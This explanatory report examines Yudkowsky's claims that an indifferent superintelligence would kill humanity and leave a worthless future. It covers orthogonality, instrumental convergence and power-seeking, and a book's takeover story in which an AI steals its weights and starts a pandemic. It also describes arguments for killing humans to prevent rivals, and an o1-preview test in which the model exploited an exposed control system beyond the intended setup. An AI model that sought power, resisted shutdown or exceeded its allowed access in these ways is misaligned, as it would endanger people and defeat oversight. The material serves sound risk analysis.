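# Whether a superintelligence indifferent to humans would leave them alive, and whether its future would be worth anything

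## The two claims and the terms they use

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, has long held one of the bleakest views of what would happen if people lost control of machines far more capable than themselves. His first claim is that a superhuman AI whose goals ignored people would kill them, because their bodies, their energy and their surroundings would be useful to it. His second is that a future that human values had not shaped in detail would contain almost nothing good, whether or not anyone lived to see it.

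The usual wording of the claim about survival comes from Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," he wrote, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else." This sentence gives only the AI's motive. In the surrounding passage, Yudkowsky supposes that the AI also has molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) or something equally fast, and can therefore rearrange all the matter in the solar system. He argues that this would kill everyone unless the AI took into account how the new arrangement would affect people and other living things.

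In *But why would the AI kill us*, MIRI president Nate Soares supposes an AI that is "truly indifferent" to people and every other creature that can feel, and asks why it would wipe out all such life that began on Earth. He does not try to settle there whether a real AI would be that indifferent.

Yudkowsky stated the claim about worth in a 2009 blog post, *Value is Fragile*. He wrote that the future will hold "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it reliably inherit the details of human morals and metamorals. Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people criticise and change their morals. He means the inheritance of goals rather than bodies, and he would be glad of a galaxy full of beings who look nothing like him and trade in goods he cannot imagine. But unless something that values such a galaxy works to bring it about, he expects a universe "tiled with paperclips",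 the stock image for matter arranged to suit a goal that no human shares.

Yudkowsky's claims in the post are more qualified than its headline. He gives the dull outcome a "very high probability", not certainty. He also holds that losing certain single elements of human value, such as the dislike of doing the same thing for ever, would ruin the future, but that losing others would not.

### Superintelligence, takeover and goals

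*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) defines superintelligence as an AI that would exceed "every human at almost every mental task" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The chess program Stockfish beats every human player but does not qualify, because it can only play chess. A machine with the same lead in chemistry, strategy and persuasion would qualify.

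Takeover means that AIs gain effectively all power over the future, against their makers' intentions. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with a story about an AI named Sable, which steals a copy of its own weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour), starts a pandemic, makes itself smarter and covers the Earth with power plants. Kraus thinks the story goes too smoothly. He regards three questions as open: how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend, whether an AI without those goals could defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. These questions mainly affect how likely takeover is. The rest of this report assumes that takeover has happened and doesn't estimate its probability, because both of Yudkowsky's claims are about what comes afterwards.

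In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) formulated the orthogonality thesis, the standard explanation of how a very clever machine could want something as pointless as paperclips. On this view, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island, and another that calculates digits of pi without end.

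Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and much of his argument depends on this definition. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit argues that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because his argument requires only that the man could still plan brilliantly.

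The thesis is about which minds are possible, but Bostrom allows exceptions. For example, a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal may be far from easy in practice. The thesis implies that high intelligence doesn't guarantee that a machine will see what is good and do it. It doesn't establish which goals real AIs will have, and any prediction about human survival depends on those goals.

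Yudkowsky's own version also denies moral internalism, the view that whoever grasps a moral truth is thereby moved to act on it. He included this denial in a list of statements that the economist Bryan Caplan answered point by point in Caplan (2016). Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but found the other statements too full of jargon to be sure about. Bostrom's version doesn't require the denial. He argues that even if moral truths do move everyone who fully understands them, a superb planner might lack whatever faculty that understanding requires.

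Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give reasons for the same intermediate steps. Both the AI that calculates pi and the AI that makes paperclips can do more with more electricity, and neither can continue if someone switches it off. Omohundro (2008) made a similar argument earlier, calling these tendencies "basic drives". Bostrom thinks the word "drives" is misleading because someone can have good reasons to do something, such as filling in a tax return, without having a drive to do it. He claims that the shared steps help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents, though not necessarily all, will probably take them. The step that matters most for human survival is acquiring matter and energy.

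The claim about worth needs a standard other than what people currently want. Yudkowsky uses values on reflection, meaning what someone would value, by their own standards, after learning more and thinking longer. He gives an example in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him, because Fred would have asked for box B if he had known. In the same essay, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which an AI would act on the wishes humanity would agree on if it knew more and had reflected further.

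Reflection matters for AIs too. An AI might treat people well for years because doing so served some other purpose, and stop when it no longer did. Soares therefore asks whether an AI would care about people "in the limit of capability, under reflection", and gives little weight to how it behaves while it is still weak.

### Indifferent, hostile and slightly kind

An indifferent AI gives no weight, for or against, to what happens to people. It is like a builder who pours a foundation over an ants' nest because the nest is where he wants to build. If he hated ants, he would also go after the nest across the road, which isn't in his way. If he cared about them very slightly, he might move the first nest before pouring, but only if that took minutes rather than weeks.

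Goals can also involve people without being kind or cruel. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* retells the book's stories about Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users talking. In the simplest story, which Yudkowsky and Soares present as a toy example, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat all day and express delight. Mink is not indifferent to people, because it has a use for them, and so they survive. If Mink prefers synthetic chat partners instead, it kills everyone.

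The serious disagreement is about whether an AI might care slightly about humans. In comments reprinted in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set spite aside and asked why anyone should be confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources on kindness, when humans, our only example of smart minds, spend more than a millionth. By kindness he meant helping weak creatures get what they want. Soares renamed this "pseudokindness" because he thinks "kindness" has too many other associations. He granted that a trillionth, spent in precisely the right way, would give people alive today a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he doubted that an AI would spend it that way. A reader can therefore accept everything Yudkowsky argues about indifferent AIs and still expect people to live, if they expect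 AIs to care slightly about humans.

### Why the claims are independent

Each of the futures below follows a takeover.

| | The future is valuable | The future is nearly worthless |
|---|---|---|
| **People survive** | An AI leaves the solar system to people and fills other galaxies with conscious beings of many kinds, who explore, learn and enjoy their lives. | An AI leaves people the Earth and its sunlight and turns everything else within reach into paperclips. |
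| **People die** | AIs strip the Earth for materials, then found a civilisation of conscious minds with curiosity, friendships and a taste for new things. | An AI with no inner experience turns the Earth, its inhabitants and all other matter within reach into paperclips. |

If an AI inherited nearly everything humans value but gave no weight to the people already alive, Yudkowsky's point about atoms would fully apply. His point about inheritance might not, since he allows that some gaps in the inheritance would leave a future worth having. People would then die, but the future could still be good. If an AI instead had a trillionth part of concern for existing people and otherwise alien goals, people might well live, but nearly everything else would be used for paperclips.

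Sotala and Gloor (2017) similarly distinguish literal extinction from what they call value extinction, in which some form of humanity may survive but an AI runs the future on values that every person now living would consider worthless. They focus on futures that the table leaves out, those with so much suffering that they are worse than an empty universe.

"Nearly worthless" here means worth very little compared with what the rest of the reachable universe might have held. An Earth with eight billion contented people would still be worth a great deal by any ordinary measure. People differ on how much the loss of the rest matters to them. Christiano disputes the prediction of death. He thinks the more important and defensible point is that good values do not arise in an AI automatically, so handing the universe over to one is a serious decision.

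### From 2004 to 2026

The idea that machines might surpass people is older than either claim. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace it to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter and would then leave human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay on CEV already contains both worries. He mentions designs that wipe out the human species and describes an AI trained to make humans smile that covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, but the idea of judging by reflection remained in use.

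The chapter on atoms followed in 2008 and the post on fragile value in 2009. Bostrom set out the two theses for academic readers in 2012 and brought them to a much larger public with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on the book, notes that Bostrom answers some critics of orthogonality by appealing to an AI with stable and overwhelming final goals, and stresses that someone *could* build such an AI.

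Between 2022 and 2024 the argument took place mostly in online forums. Soares wrote a series of posts against the hope that people would be spared, and Christiano answered that AI takeover has about a 50% probability of killing billions. He thought this was bad enough, and that people who argued for certain death were getting into fights where they looked unreasonable. Yudkowsky argued in a 2024 post that superintelligences would not leave even a little sunlight for Earth. The person who compiled the exchange felt that something in it was still unresolved and that the participants were tired of arguing with one another.

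Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Soares attached the same conditions when the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked him whether superhuman AI would kill us all. The book's claim is larger than the one from 2008 because it adds that present methods would produce an AI with alien goals and that the AI would win.

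The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, and *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* named it among the year's best books. Reviewers were split. Adam Becker, in *The Atlantic*, found no evidence-based scientific case in it, and Gary Marcus, in *The Times Literary Supplement*, thought it overstated a real worry. Alexander, who is sympathetic, was struck by how much more confident the authors are than their colleagues. He guesses that MIRI puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 95 to 99%. He reports that people in AI safety usually put the chance of catastrophe at 5, 15 or 30%, and he puts his own figure below 25%.

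By September 2026, general news outlets were covering the subject, after researchers at the AI company Anthropic had warned publicly that AI might kill everyone. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe: about 20% from Elon Musk, 10 to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10 to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who calls such numbers wild guesses. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. The figures therefore cannot be used as estimates of the chance that people would die if AI took over, let alone of how much the future would then be worth.

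## Why an indifferent AI would destroy what people need to live

Omohundro and Bostrom both list acquiring resources among the steps that almost any capable agent has reason to take. Bostrom writes that an AI that only wants to calculate pi would have reason "in many situations, to acquire an unlimited amount of physical resources" and to remove threats if it could (quoted in the philosopher Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*). He adds that people might be threats and are certainly resources. According to *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers.

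In *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares describes three ways an indifferent AI could kill people. It could use the living world, including human bodies, as fuel and material. It could take the Sun's light, or otherwise ruin the conditions people live in, as a side effect of its industry. Or it could kill people to stop them from building a rival.

### Bodies and the biosphere

The AI would gain mainly energy from the living world. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area, but he warns that he hasn't done the calculation for years. The ratio is the same in a paper he co-wrote with Benson-Tilsen, though that is hardly independent confirmation. Its figures are about 10 million joules of sunlight per square metre of land each day, and about 100 million joules of chemical energy in the average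 square metre's biomass.

A rough check supports the ratio Soares gave from memory. Sunlight averages about 340 watts per square metre at the top of the atmosphere, and about half of that reaches the ground, which makes 15 million joules per square metre a day. A hundred million joules is the heat from burning five or six kilograms of dry wood, a believable average for each square metre across forests, grasslands and deserts. The true ratio may therefore be nearer seven than ten.

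However, the AI could burn the biosphere only once, while sunlight keeps coming. The Earth's land, about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, holds about 1.5 × 10²² joules in its biomass. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second, so it emits that much energy in about 40 millionths of a second.

Human bodies matter even less as raw material. Eight billion people averaging 50 kilograms, children included, have a total mass of 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms, while the Earth's mass is 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms. Yudkowsky famously wrote that people are made of atoms an AI could use for something else, but those atoms are about one part in fifteen trillion of the planet's mass.

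Soares accepts that there is far more energy outside the biosphere, but argues that the AI can take both the Sun and the biosphere. It has a reason to take the biosphere as long as that yields more energy than collecting it uses. Extra energy early on might also let the AI launch its space probes sooner and reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range. People would die even if the AI never touched their bodies, because everything they eat is part of the biosphere.

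In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us*, Christiano agreed that burning the biosphere could speed the AI up slightly. But he called this a rounding error compared with the time the AI would save by not having to keep the Earth liveable during construction.

### Heat, sunlight and the planet itself

Christiano also thought the by-products of rapid industry were a much more important and plausible danger than a Dyson swarm. One such by-product is waste heat. Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat, which the Earth can only lose by radiating it into space. People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, six thousand times as much, so human waste heat hardly affects its average temperature.

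This changes after surprisingly few doublings. The power a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the average surface temperature would be roughly

T = 288 × (1 + W/S)^(1/4) kelvin,

where W is the waste heat, S is the absorbed sunlight and 288 kelvin (15 °C) is about today's average. Ten doublings of present energy use would make the surface about 12 degrees warmer. Eleven would bring the average to 37 °C and twelve to 55 °C, while fourteen would take it past the boiling point of water. The formula ignores feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would probably make the warming worse.

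If the AI's industry doubled its energy use every year, it would make most of the planet unliveable in about eleven years. This assumes that the energy comes from fusion, or from collectors in space that beam it down. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because they mostly use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway. Letting the surface heat up would allow the AI's industry to expand faster. If its machines work well at 80 °C, the AI has no reason of its own to stop at 25 °C.

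An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would have about two billion times as much energy as one that used only the sunlight that falls on the Earth. This estimate is based on the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth, for which Yudkowsky uses a figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*.

Whether the biosphere would then freeze, as Soares says, depends on what the AI does with the energy. If the collectors orbited between the Earth and the Sun, used the light and gave off heat in all directions, the Earth would still receive that heat as infrared. Plants can't live on infrared, so people would starve rather than freeze. If the AI stored the energy or beamed it elsewhere, people would freeze as well. Yudkowsky's post discusses leaving a hole in the shell so that ordinary sunlight could reach the Earth, which would deprive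 the AI of that same tiny fraction of its energy.

An AI with that much power could also take the Earth apart for its 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms of iron, oxygen, silicon and other elements. Lifting all of that matter out of the planet's gravity would take a little over 2 × 10³² joules, about what the Sun gives off in a week. The AI would have enough energy, though the work would take much longer than a week because the machinery would have to handle the heat. People would lose the ground and the air long before the work was finished.

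On these numbers, if an indifferent AI killed everyone, it would probably do so by destroying the conditions people need to live, rather than by using their atoms, as in Yudkowsky's sentence. Human bodies would be worth almost nothing to it, but it could gain a lot from letting the Earth's surface get hot, capturing all of the Sun's output or using the bulk of the planet as material, and people couldn't survive any of these.

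### Removing possible rivals

Soares's other reason is that people who have just built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the AI even if people alone may not. The AI could try to monitor everyone for ever, but people would try to get round the monitoring, and Soares thinks killing them would be much easier.

This argument is most convincing early on, before the AI has secured control. Christiano expects that a fairly weak AI might kill many people during a takeover, either to carry out threats or because it couldn't otherwise be sure they were harmless. Once an AI controls the world's chip factories and power stations, people have very little to build a rival with. Another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us* argued that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with what keeps the person alive. If that is right, an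 established AI would gain very little safety by killing people, but even that small gain would be reason enough for a truly indifferent AI to kill them.

### A model with regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model partly to answer people who expected powerful AIs to leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant. It divides the universe into *n* regions. Each region *i* is in some state *sᵢ*, and at each step the AI chooses an action there. Actions can use up resources or produce them, and the AI can carry resources from one region to another. Its utility, the quantity it tries to make as large as possible, is a sum over the final states of the regions:

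U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

Let *h* be the region where people live. The AI is indifferent to *h* if Uₕ is a constant, *c*, whatever happens there. Let *u* be the most utility the AI can get from all the other regions without using anything from *h*. Suppose some course of action in *h* never leaves the AI with less than it put in, and at some point produces something new. Solar panels are like this, since they take energy to make and later return more. Suppose also that the AI could use what it gains to get more than *u* from the other regions.

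A plan that takes nothing from *h* scores at most *u* + *c*. The plan that takes from *h* and uses the proceeds scores more, so every optimal plan takes something from *h*. If the AI does care about *h*, but the best and worst possible states of *h* differ by at most Δ in utility, the conclusion still holds whenever the proceeds would yield more than *u* + Δ elsewhere.

Taking something from *h* might only mean putting a few solar panels in a desert, though. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy example, the Bit Universe, to describe an AI that strips the region. Every region contains the same number of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt. The AI can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible outside *h*, and it is indifferent to the bits inside *h*.

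Suppose there are a hundred bits in *h* and a million 0s elsewhere. The AI burns all hundred, or all but one, even though they are few by comparison, because burning each one lets it change another 0 into a 1. If the AI does care about *h*, it still changes what it can into 1s and burns nearly everything else, which doesn't help people unless they happen to want 1s.

The model rests on some strong assumptions. The AI always finds the best possible plan. No real machine could do that, although Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect that a good enough approximation would also strip a region if it could work out how. The AI is not part of the world it acts on. Only final states count, so it is never in a hurry, and extra resources never get in its way. Regions affect one another only through the resources the AI holds, and the model includes other powerful agents only to the extent that the AI can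 predict their reactions. The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that results that depend on so many assumptions can give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations.

The most important assumption for human survival is that the AI still has a use for more energy. If every bit outside *h* were already a 1, the AI would gain nothing by burning the bits in *h*.

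### Whether the AI would keep wanting more

Gallow doesn't think an AI would necessarily go after resources just because they would be useful to it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he cares more about the time it would take.

He tests the idea with an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires nobody has chosen. He gives each complete way the world might go a random score for how much Sia wants it, independent of the other scores and with no outcome favored in advance. In a single decision, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, such as seizing a power station or dancing.

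Gallow does find that Sia leans towards acts with more predictable results, acts that lead to more choices later on and, in many decisions, acts that keep her present desires. He considers this last tendency the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals.

The lean towards more choices isn't the same as a wish to survive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same offer again if she lives. Other things being equal, a Sia who picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it will probably play, because more of the possible plans begin that way. Gallow warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably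 won't say either.

Gallow's result about pairs of acts doesn't show what Sia would probably do when there are many decisions to make. Even if either of any two complete plans were equally likely to be better, nearly all the best plans could still begin by gathering resources, since resources make so many more outcomes possible. Replying to a reader who thought most random goals would favour gaining control early, Gallow said he was not at all confident what would happen in that case.

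Random desires are not reassuring for people either. If no particular act is likely, then neither is keeping the Earth's temperature, air and light within the narrow range that people need. Gallow asks whether Sia, a hypothetical superintelligence with random desires, would try to exterminate humanity, but waste heat from a plan that had nothing to do with people could kill everyone. The plan would have to use an enormous amount of energy to release that much heat.

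In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims: power might help with most goals, most intelligent agents might therefore pursue it, and they might pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad thinks the usual arguments don't establish the third claim, which the case for catastrophe depends on. He says money would help him too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

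He focuses on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Their AI moves between states that carry rewards, including shutdown, which it can never leave. For most of the possible ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, the AI does better by avoiding shutdown, because the other states offer it more options. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such AIs would also tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents.

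Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown is a long way from taking over the world, and that the conjecture needs much more argument. He also imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the AI can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that the AI will tend to go there. Either adding Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger, or counting states is a poor way to predict what an AI will do.

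Finally, Thorstad doubts that shuffled rewards reveal much about any actual agent. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He could do many worse things to her, and there are even more ways to rearrange his preferences so that he would want to do one of them, but that doesn't mean he came close to being a criminal.

Much of this bears on whether an AI would be indifferent, rather than on what an indifferent AI would do. Thorstad doesn't rob the bank because he respects other people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly suggest that AIs might want power, but not enough to seek human extinction, just as a state might give at least modest weight to the welfare of people in other states. An indifferent AI would lack this restraint, but Thorstad's question about degree still applies to it, because its goal might require very little.

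Tarsney defends a limited version of the convergence claim. He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but argues that we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. He expects the idea to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An AI that has already taken over the world is such an agent, so his defence is strongest in the case that matters here.

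### Goals that have an end

Some goals clearly don't require the Sun. Gallow points out that if an AI's only aim is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources or take people apart would only delay the delivery. An AI might also use limited resources because of how it chooses plans. In 1956 Herbert Simon suggested agents that "satisfice", meaning they carry out any plan that passes some threshold instead of looking for the best one.

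Even an AI with a modest goal can have a use for more resources. Arbital's wiki article *Instrumental convergence* groups an AI whose only goal is to keep a single button pressed with AIs that want paperclips or diamonds. Holding down a button takes almost no energy, but an AI that wants it to stay pressed for as long as possible can always add another guard, another spare part or a better defence against asteroids.

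In MIRI's post, Yudkowsky gives several replies to the hope for an easygoing AI. One is that a satisficer, which accepts any plan that is good enough, may build a maximiser, because that plan would also be good enough. For a very lazy person who could create hard-working genies, creating them might be the laziest thing to do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same point. This argument proves that the satisficer's rule allows it to build a maximiser, but not that it would. That depends on how it chooses among good enough plans, and a smaller helper might do just as well.

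Yudkowsky also expects AI companies to select for persistence, because they want AIs that can cure cancer and he doesn't believe a mind that gives up easily could do it. If an OpenAI model escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would consider it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or one of a dozen start-ups would keep building AIs.

His evidence is a security test of OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview. The model was supposed to break into a program and read hidden text, but the program had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model searched the network, found a control system that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text.

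That persistence served a goal with an obvious end, so it is weak evidence that an AI would want ever more energy after getting what it was asked for. The argument from selection is better when there are many AIs. Even if most of them were content with a few gigawatts, people would still lose the sunlight if one wanted all of it and the others didn't stop it.

The reply that assumes the least about the AI concerns goals with many parts. Suppose training leaves an AI with a hundred separate wants, and it can satisfy ninety-nine of them with few resources. If it can always do slightly better on the last one by using more energy, that want gives it a reason to enclose the Sun. Yudkowsky thinks at least one such want is likely, because a goal about the whole world is simpler than one with added limits on space, time and effort. That is a guess about what training produces, and he gives no direct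 evidence for it in the MIRI post.

If an AI's goals are messy enough to include one want that no amount of energy can satisfy, they might also include a slight wish to leave existing people alone. The AI would then no longer be indifferent, and people's survival would depend on whether that wish outweighed its desire to use the sunlight they need.

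## What it would cost an AI to leave people alive

How weak that wish could be depends on how much of an AI's resources sparing people would use. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt ranks three options by the resources they would take. Scanning people's brains and keeping them as uploads, meaning computer emulations, would take the least. Keeping their bodies alive in shelters would take more, and preserving the Earth would take the most. Greenblatt guesses that uploads might take about a trillionth of everything the AIs will eventually have, and that even an intact Earth would probably take less than a billionth. He calls his notes low-effort, but much of the arithmetic is easy to check.

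### Energy

A living brain runs on about 20 watts. If uploads were no more efficient, eight billion of them would use 160 gigawatts, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the Sun's output. Storing the scans without running them would take almost no resources. People might not regard either option as survival. Greenblatt counts uploading as death unless the person agrees to it or would be fine with it on reflection, and a scan that is never run doesn't extend anyone's life.

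In his post for MIRI, Yudkowsky calculates that eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts of power, at about 100 watts per body. That is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output and a tiny part of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. He argues that an AI that wanted people to live wouldn't need a large solar system to support them.

The 800 gigawatts cover only the food energy that bodies burn. Crops turn very roughly 1% of the light they receive into food, so growing that much food in shelters would take something like 80,000 gigawatts of light. People now use another 20,000 gigawatts for everything else. On these assumptions, shelters with a present-day standard of living would need about 100,000 gigawatts, or a quarter of a trillionth of what the Sun gives off.

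An intact Earth needs its ordinary sunlight. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius R, and the Sun's light spreads over a sphere whose radius d is the distance between them. The Earth therefore intercepts a fraction

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the light, with R at 6.4 million metres and d at 150 billion. This is about one part in 2.2 billion, or 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. Yudkowsky got his figure from OpenAI's o1 and only checked its order of magnitude, but it is right. Sunlight for the whole planet would thus take about 1,700 times as much power as the shelters.

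An AI with a Dyson swarm would lose only this fraction if it left a gap that followed the Earth around the Sun. That would be awkward to arrange, because collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does. At Mercury's distance they orbit in 88 days, so they would keep crossing the line between the Sun and the Earth, and each would have to turn edge-on as it passed.

A fixed ring, left open along the Earth's whole orbit, would work wherever the Earth was in its orbit. A ring as wide as the Earth covers R/d of the sphere, about 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is nearly 100,000 times as much as the moving gap. Every orbit round the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit, so collectors in ordinary orbits couldn't stay out of the ring altogether and would have to turn edge-on at each crossing.

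Both figures treat the Sun as a point, but it is 109 times as wide as the Earth. For people to see the whole Sun through a swarm at Mercury's distance, the moving gap would have to cover about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, and the fixed ring about 0.7%. Nearly all the light coming through would miss the Earth, though, and the AI could catch it with more collectors farther out. With enough of them, either design would lose little more than the light that hits the Earth.

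The AI would also have to aim the infrared from the swarm's collectors carefully to avoid cooking the Earth, as Yudkowsky and Soares note in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, an answer on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If the swarm turned all the Sun's light into heat and radiated it evenly, the Earth would receive about as much infrared as it now receives sunlight. Sunlight would still come through the gap as well, and for the two together the waste-heat formula from the previous section gives an average surface temperature of nearly 70 °C. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI could probably prevent this with some effort.

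### Lost time

Greenblatt thinks energy matters much less than delay. An AI that spares people has to hold back part of its industry for a while, which postpones everything that comes later. It could build at full speed until it was able to put up shelters, pause whatever would kill people while it moved them in, and then resume. To keep the Earth itself liveable, it would have to move its heaviest industry into space before the waste heat built up. Greenblatt expects that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

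A later start means fewer resources because the universe is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. A signal sent today at the speed of light can only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years, according to Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this region the affectable universe. Its radius, measured on a scale that factors out the expansion, shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about

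3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1 / 5,500,000,000.

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three of the 20 billion galaxies now within reach. At his rounded rate, the losses from various delays are as follows.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| Two days | about one in a trillion | a fiftieth of one |
| One month | one in 60 billion | a third of one |
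| One year | one in 5 billion | three or four |
| Five years | one in a billion | about 20 |
| 5,000 years | one in a million | about 20,000 |
| 50 million years | 1% | about 200 million |

Greenblatt's numbers fit this well. A month's delay would lose the AI much less than a billionth of the eventual total, and his figure of a trillionth for uploads corresponds to a delay of about two days. He doesn't derive the month, but he could be badly wrong about it and the loss would still be tiny, because even a year's delay would lose much less than a billionth. Christiano also guessed that keeping the Earth liveable enough for people to survive would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year.

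Ord finds almost the same proportional losses for spacecraft at any speed from 2% of the speed of light upwards. He also says that making the spacecraft faster by just one part in 5 billion would make up for a year's delay. An AI might well want to spend more than a month improving its spacecraft, in which case it could build the shelters in the meantime without losing anything.

Stars also burn fuel while the AI waits, but a star like the Sun uses only about a ten-billionth of its fuel in a year, so this adds little to what the AI would lose by waiting. Ord's limits assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts, but he warns that this isn't settled. If the expansion doesn't keep accelerating, a delay might not put any galaxies permanently out of reach, and the AI would lose even less by sparing people.

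Even so, a third of a galaxy contains tens of billions of stars, and whether an AI would consider that a lot depends on its goals.

### Whether niceness has hidden costs

One commenter in the forum debate argued that being nice to humans would burden an AI far more than people assume. Humans would always need resources, and would need more as they prospered. The burden would be heaviest at the start, when their needs would be largest relative to what the AI owns. Above all, the commenter thought that humans would make everything harder to calculate, just as hanging one pendulum from another makes the motion harder to predict. An AI that always had to allow for humans would lose shortcuts in its planning, software and even hardware. The commenter concluded that merely working out how much sunlight to spare would probably take more effort than the sunlight was worth.

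That conclusion looks wrong by a huge margin. The sunlight that reaches the Earth in one second carries enough energy to run a one-gigawatt computing centre for more than five years.

The worry that people's needs would grow isn't much stronger, because the AI would decide how much they got. Even if it eventually let them have the entire Sun, that would be a negligible part of its resources, since Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains at least 10²¹ stars.

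The point about complexity has some merit, but it applies mainly to the places where people live. As far as anyone knows, there are no people in other galaxies, so an AI's plans for those galaxies wouldn't have to allow for them. Even in the solar system, it could replace much of the modelling with a simple rule, such as keeping its machines a certain distance from the Earth. This would be harder in the early years, when the AI's factories and the people would be on the same planet. The commenter doesn't estimate how much the extra care would slow the factories down, but the slowdown would have to delay the whole expansion by five years before the AI lost even a billionth of what it could otherwise gain.

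### What the Arnault analogy proves

Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence would give up little by leaving the Earth its sunlight. In his MIRI post, he responds to people who want faster AI development and argue that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. If Arnault has $170 billion, the fraction of the Sun's light that falls on the Earth corresponds to $77.18. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault will not give you $77.18 just because he can afford it.

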